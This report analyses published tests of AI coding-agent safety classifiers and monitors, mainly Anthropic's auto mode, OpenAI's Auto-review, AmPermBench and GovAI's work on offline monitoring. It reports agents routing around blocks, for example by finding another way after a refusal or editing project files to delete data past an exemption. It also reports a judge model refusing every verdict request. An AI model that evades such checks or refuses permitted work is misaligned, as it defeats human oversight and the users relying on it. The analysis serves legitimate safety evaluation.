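The second stage can only release actions that the first stage stopped, so adding it was bound to reduce false alarms and increase misses. Its usefulness depends on how selectively it releases them. It released 95% of the stopped actions that were harmless and about 11% of those that were real violations.

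Suppose 1 in 1,000 actions is a violation. Over a million actions, the second stage would let through about 104 more violations than the first stage alone and avoid about 81,000 false alarms. The second stage is worth having unless one missed violation does at least as much harm as roughly 780 needless interruptions. Even with both stages, only about one block in six would stop a real violation at that base rate.

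The miss rate is very uncertain. Seventeen percent of 52 is 9 violations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% figure does not match a whole number of cases (3 of 52 is 5.8% and 4 is 7.7%), so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The increase between the stages is only five or six actions. The 52 cases also leave out violations that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to catch too. The false-alarm rate is much more certain, since about 40 blocks in 10,000 actions give an interval of 0.3% to 0.5%, but it applies only to the kind of work that Anthropic's employees do.

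In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes), the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The probability behind the first stage's yes or no is itself a violation score, and a threshold on it could also produce a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. A comparison between that threshold and the second stage would be useful, but it is missing. Chegini and colleagues found that written reasoning usually lowers recall at strict false-alarm rates, so it isn't obvious that the second stage would have higher recall.

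### Human approval against the classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* argued that the classifier is at least as safe as a typical user answering permission prompts. Users approved 97% of those prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, and Anthropic therefore ran an experiment.

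A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command (which never ran). Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier. Its published counts fill in this table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
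|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so blocking whatever either of them refused would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

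The gap is too large to be chance. But Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either side on the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked every command would have caught 100%. The 0.4% figure from March makes indiscriminate blocking unlikely, though it comes from different actions and an earlier version. The sessions contained many routine prompts, so Anthropic should be able to calculate the missing rates easily.

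The people probably did worse in this setting than they would at work, because they had no code or data of their own at stake. A developer guarding a real database might read more carefully. The setting may also have made the classifier look better than it is, because a clearly dangerous command is easier to classify than an action that is wrong only because the user didn't authorise it.

### The other evidence from August

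Anthropic also had a language model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data, and Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged them. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker than the experiment because it includes only flagged sessions. If 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions were flagged, the percentages would correspond to 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, which reverses the result. Anthropic does not give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so the manual sessions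 may have involved riskier work.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding runs. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Apollo tested the new version, including on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. On those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. Across all attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

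Again there is no false-alarm rate, so part of the gain could come from the classifier blocking more actions overall, harmless ones included. The few new misses suggest that more than the threshold changed, because lowering the threshold can't by itself turn a catch into a miss. They could also be noise, since the classifier doesn't always give the same verdict on the same action.

Anthropic commissioned a further test from the company Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, 5.83% succeeded with that product's own judge, called Auto-review, and 19.03% without it. (OpenAI released a new version of the judge shortly before Anthropic published these results.)

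The test is more informative about the agents than about the judges. Without a classifier, only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Codex's judge cut successful attacks by about 70%.

Customer reports don't show how many blocks were mistakes either. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts on Anthropic's site, reports that roughly 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and treats this as a sign that the classifier does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. All of Gusto's blocks could have been mistakes, or none of them, and someone would have to label them to find out.

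### An outside test with an 81% miss rate

Anthropic ran or commissioned all the tests described so far. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and ETH Zurich ran an independent test in spring 2026 and got a very different result. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 tasks of four kinds: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files.

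Each task places permitted targets alongside forbidden ones. For example, a user asks the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", and the cluster holds two jobs for that ticket, only one of which the agent may cancel. Some requests name the exact target, while others give only a range of tickets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks in auto mode. A language model then labelled each action by comparing its targets with a fixed list, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

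| Actions | Violations missed | Miss rate | Harmless actions stopped | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 | 81.0% | 22 of 111 | 19.8% |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 | 70.3% | 22 of 69 | 31.9% |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 | 100% | 0 of 42 | 0% |

The bottom row shows the result of exempting project files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them, which had the same effect in the test environment. The exemption let these edits through as routine coding. The agent wasn't trying to evade anything. Real projects have this risk only if files in the project folder control live systems, as when a team defines its servers in code.

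Those edits explain less than half of the misses, and excluding them lowers the miss rate only to 70%. The more serious problem is in the middle row, where the classifier stopped 27 of 91 violations (30%) and 22 of 69 harmless actions (32%). On these tasks it did no better than blocking at random, and changing its threshold would not help.

The classifier responded to how risky a task looked. On tasks in production or shared environments, the software stopped 25% of violations, compared with 12% elsewhere, but it also stopped 35% of harmless actions, compared with 9% elsewhere. The word "production" lowered the threshold for stopping an action without helping the classifier tell permitted targets from forbidden ones.

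The gate made little difference to how often the agent completed tasks safely. The rate was 29.7% (about 38 of 128 tasks) with no permission checks and 32.8% (about 42) in auto mode, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Ji and colleagues do not regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17%, because they built a stress test at the exact boundary of what the user had authorised. The type of failure is also similar. When Anthropic's classifier failed, it usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, and nearly everything in AmPermBench depends on consent.

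### Rules that nobody had told the classifier

In many of these tasks, the classifier lacked the information needed to determine the right answer. Yang and colleagues reran the benchmark in autumn 2026 on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Qwen team. They counted only actions that a product had sent to its judge, which excluded exempt file edits. Of the 143 violations, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. For example, one request asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request did not say so.

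Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating the permitted scope, and gave the judges the same actions again. The last two columns show the effect.

| Product | Miss rate in live runs | False-alarm rate in live runs | Misses when judged again, without and with the scope | False alarms when judged again, without and with the scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% (19 of 52) | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
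| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% (12 of 116) | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% (15 of 49) | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which moving a threshold cannot achieve. The missing information was therefore the main cause of the judges' poor discrimination. These are best-case results, because the added sentences came from the answer key and real users will state the scope less completely. The sentences also helped the three agents, which proposed no violations when they repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated.

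Better models did not make up for the missing rules. Codex and Qwen Code missed no fewer violations with a stronger judge. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24 with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, but only because that model refused all 197 requests for a second-stage verdict and the software treats a refusal as a block. On 224 authorised actions from another benchmark, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

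The experiment also shows that yes-or-no verdicts can be unstable. Across three rounds with the standard model, Claude Code's judge missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 violations. With a violation score, an operator could see which of those actions lay close to the threshold and send them to a person.

False alarms were common even on less ambiguous work. On banking and office-chat tasks from a prompt-injection benchmark, Claude Code's judge blocked about 12% of authorised actions, thirty times the rate Anthropic reported for its employees. Codex blocked 0.7% of them.

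### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex relies on its judge for fewer decisions than Claude Code does. The agent works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network, and the judge reviews only requests to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The judge approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent found another way in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

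They also report how often the judge caught staged violations:

- 90.3% of cases in which an overeager agent leaks data, weakens security or does something irreversible
- 99.3% of prompt injections that run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data, or 90.2% with deletion and tampering included (the researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious)
- 96.1% of the runs in a hard monitoring benchmark, where refusing any one action in the run counts as a catch

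No false-alarm rate is available for actions that someone had checked and found harmless. The closest measurement comes from Trębacz and colleagues, who found that the classifier approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. If nearly all of those requests were harmless, the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.9% of reviewed requests.

OpenAI's miss rate of about 10% and Anthropic's 17% don't show which judge is better, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones. Anthropic's judge missed only 5.7% of synthetic leaks. On the tasks given to both judges in the AmPermBench rerun, Codex missed more violations and raised fewer false alarms, as a judge with a higher threshold would.

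Codex's judge also rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. When the scope was stated, it gave 76 of the 84 violations a low authorisation rating. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the action was small or reversible. Yang and colleagues count these approvals as errors. An operator following the cost rule might accept some of them, since a minor violation does little damage, but should make that choice deliberately. The judge's policy is open source, and companies and individual users can replace it with their own, according to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*.

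Trębacz and colleagues warn that red-teamers misled the judge, and that it never reviews what an agent does inside the sandbox. They do not consider the judge a defence against a model that hides its intentions.

### Published figures on monitoring inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic also monitor the agents their own staff use. These monitors read the record of a run after the agent has acted, so they can't block anything. They flag suspicious records for people to examine. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that outsiders can't tell from the published figures how well this works.

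Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer, because later filters can discard a flagged record. The difference could be large. Suppose the monitors cover 90% of the agents' work and flag 95% of the attacks in it, the filters keep 70% of those, and the reviewers recognise 80% of what they read. The whole process then catches

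$$0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.70 \times 0.80 \approx 48\%$$

of attacks, although the published figure would be 95%.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every record that employees had flagged independently. As GovAI points out, this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. The roughly 1,000 alerts from tens of millions of coding runs also don't show what the monitor missed.

GovAI asks companies to publish the share of their agents' output that they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach reviewers, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. It also asks them to make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. GovAI does not ask for a false-alarm rate, though that rate determines how many harmless records reviewers have to read for each real attack.
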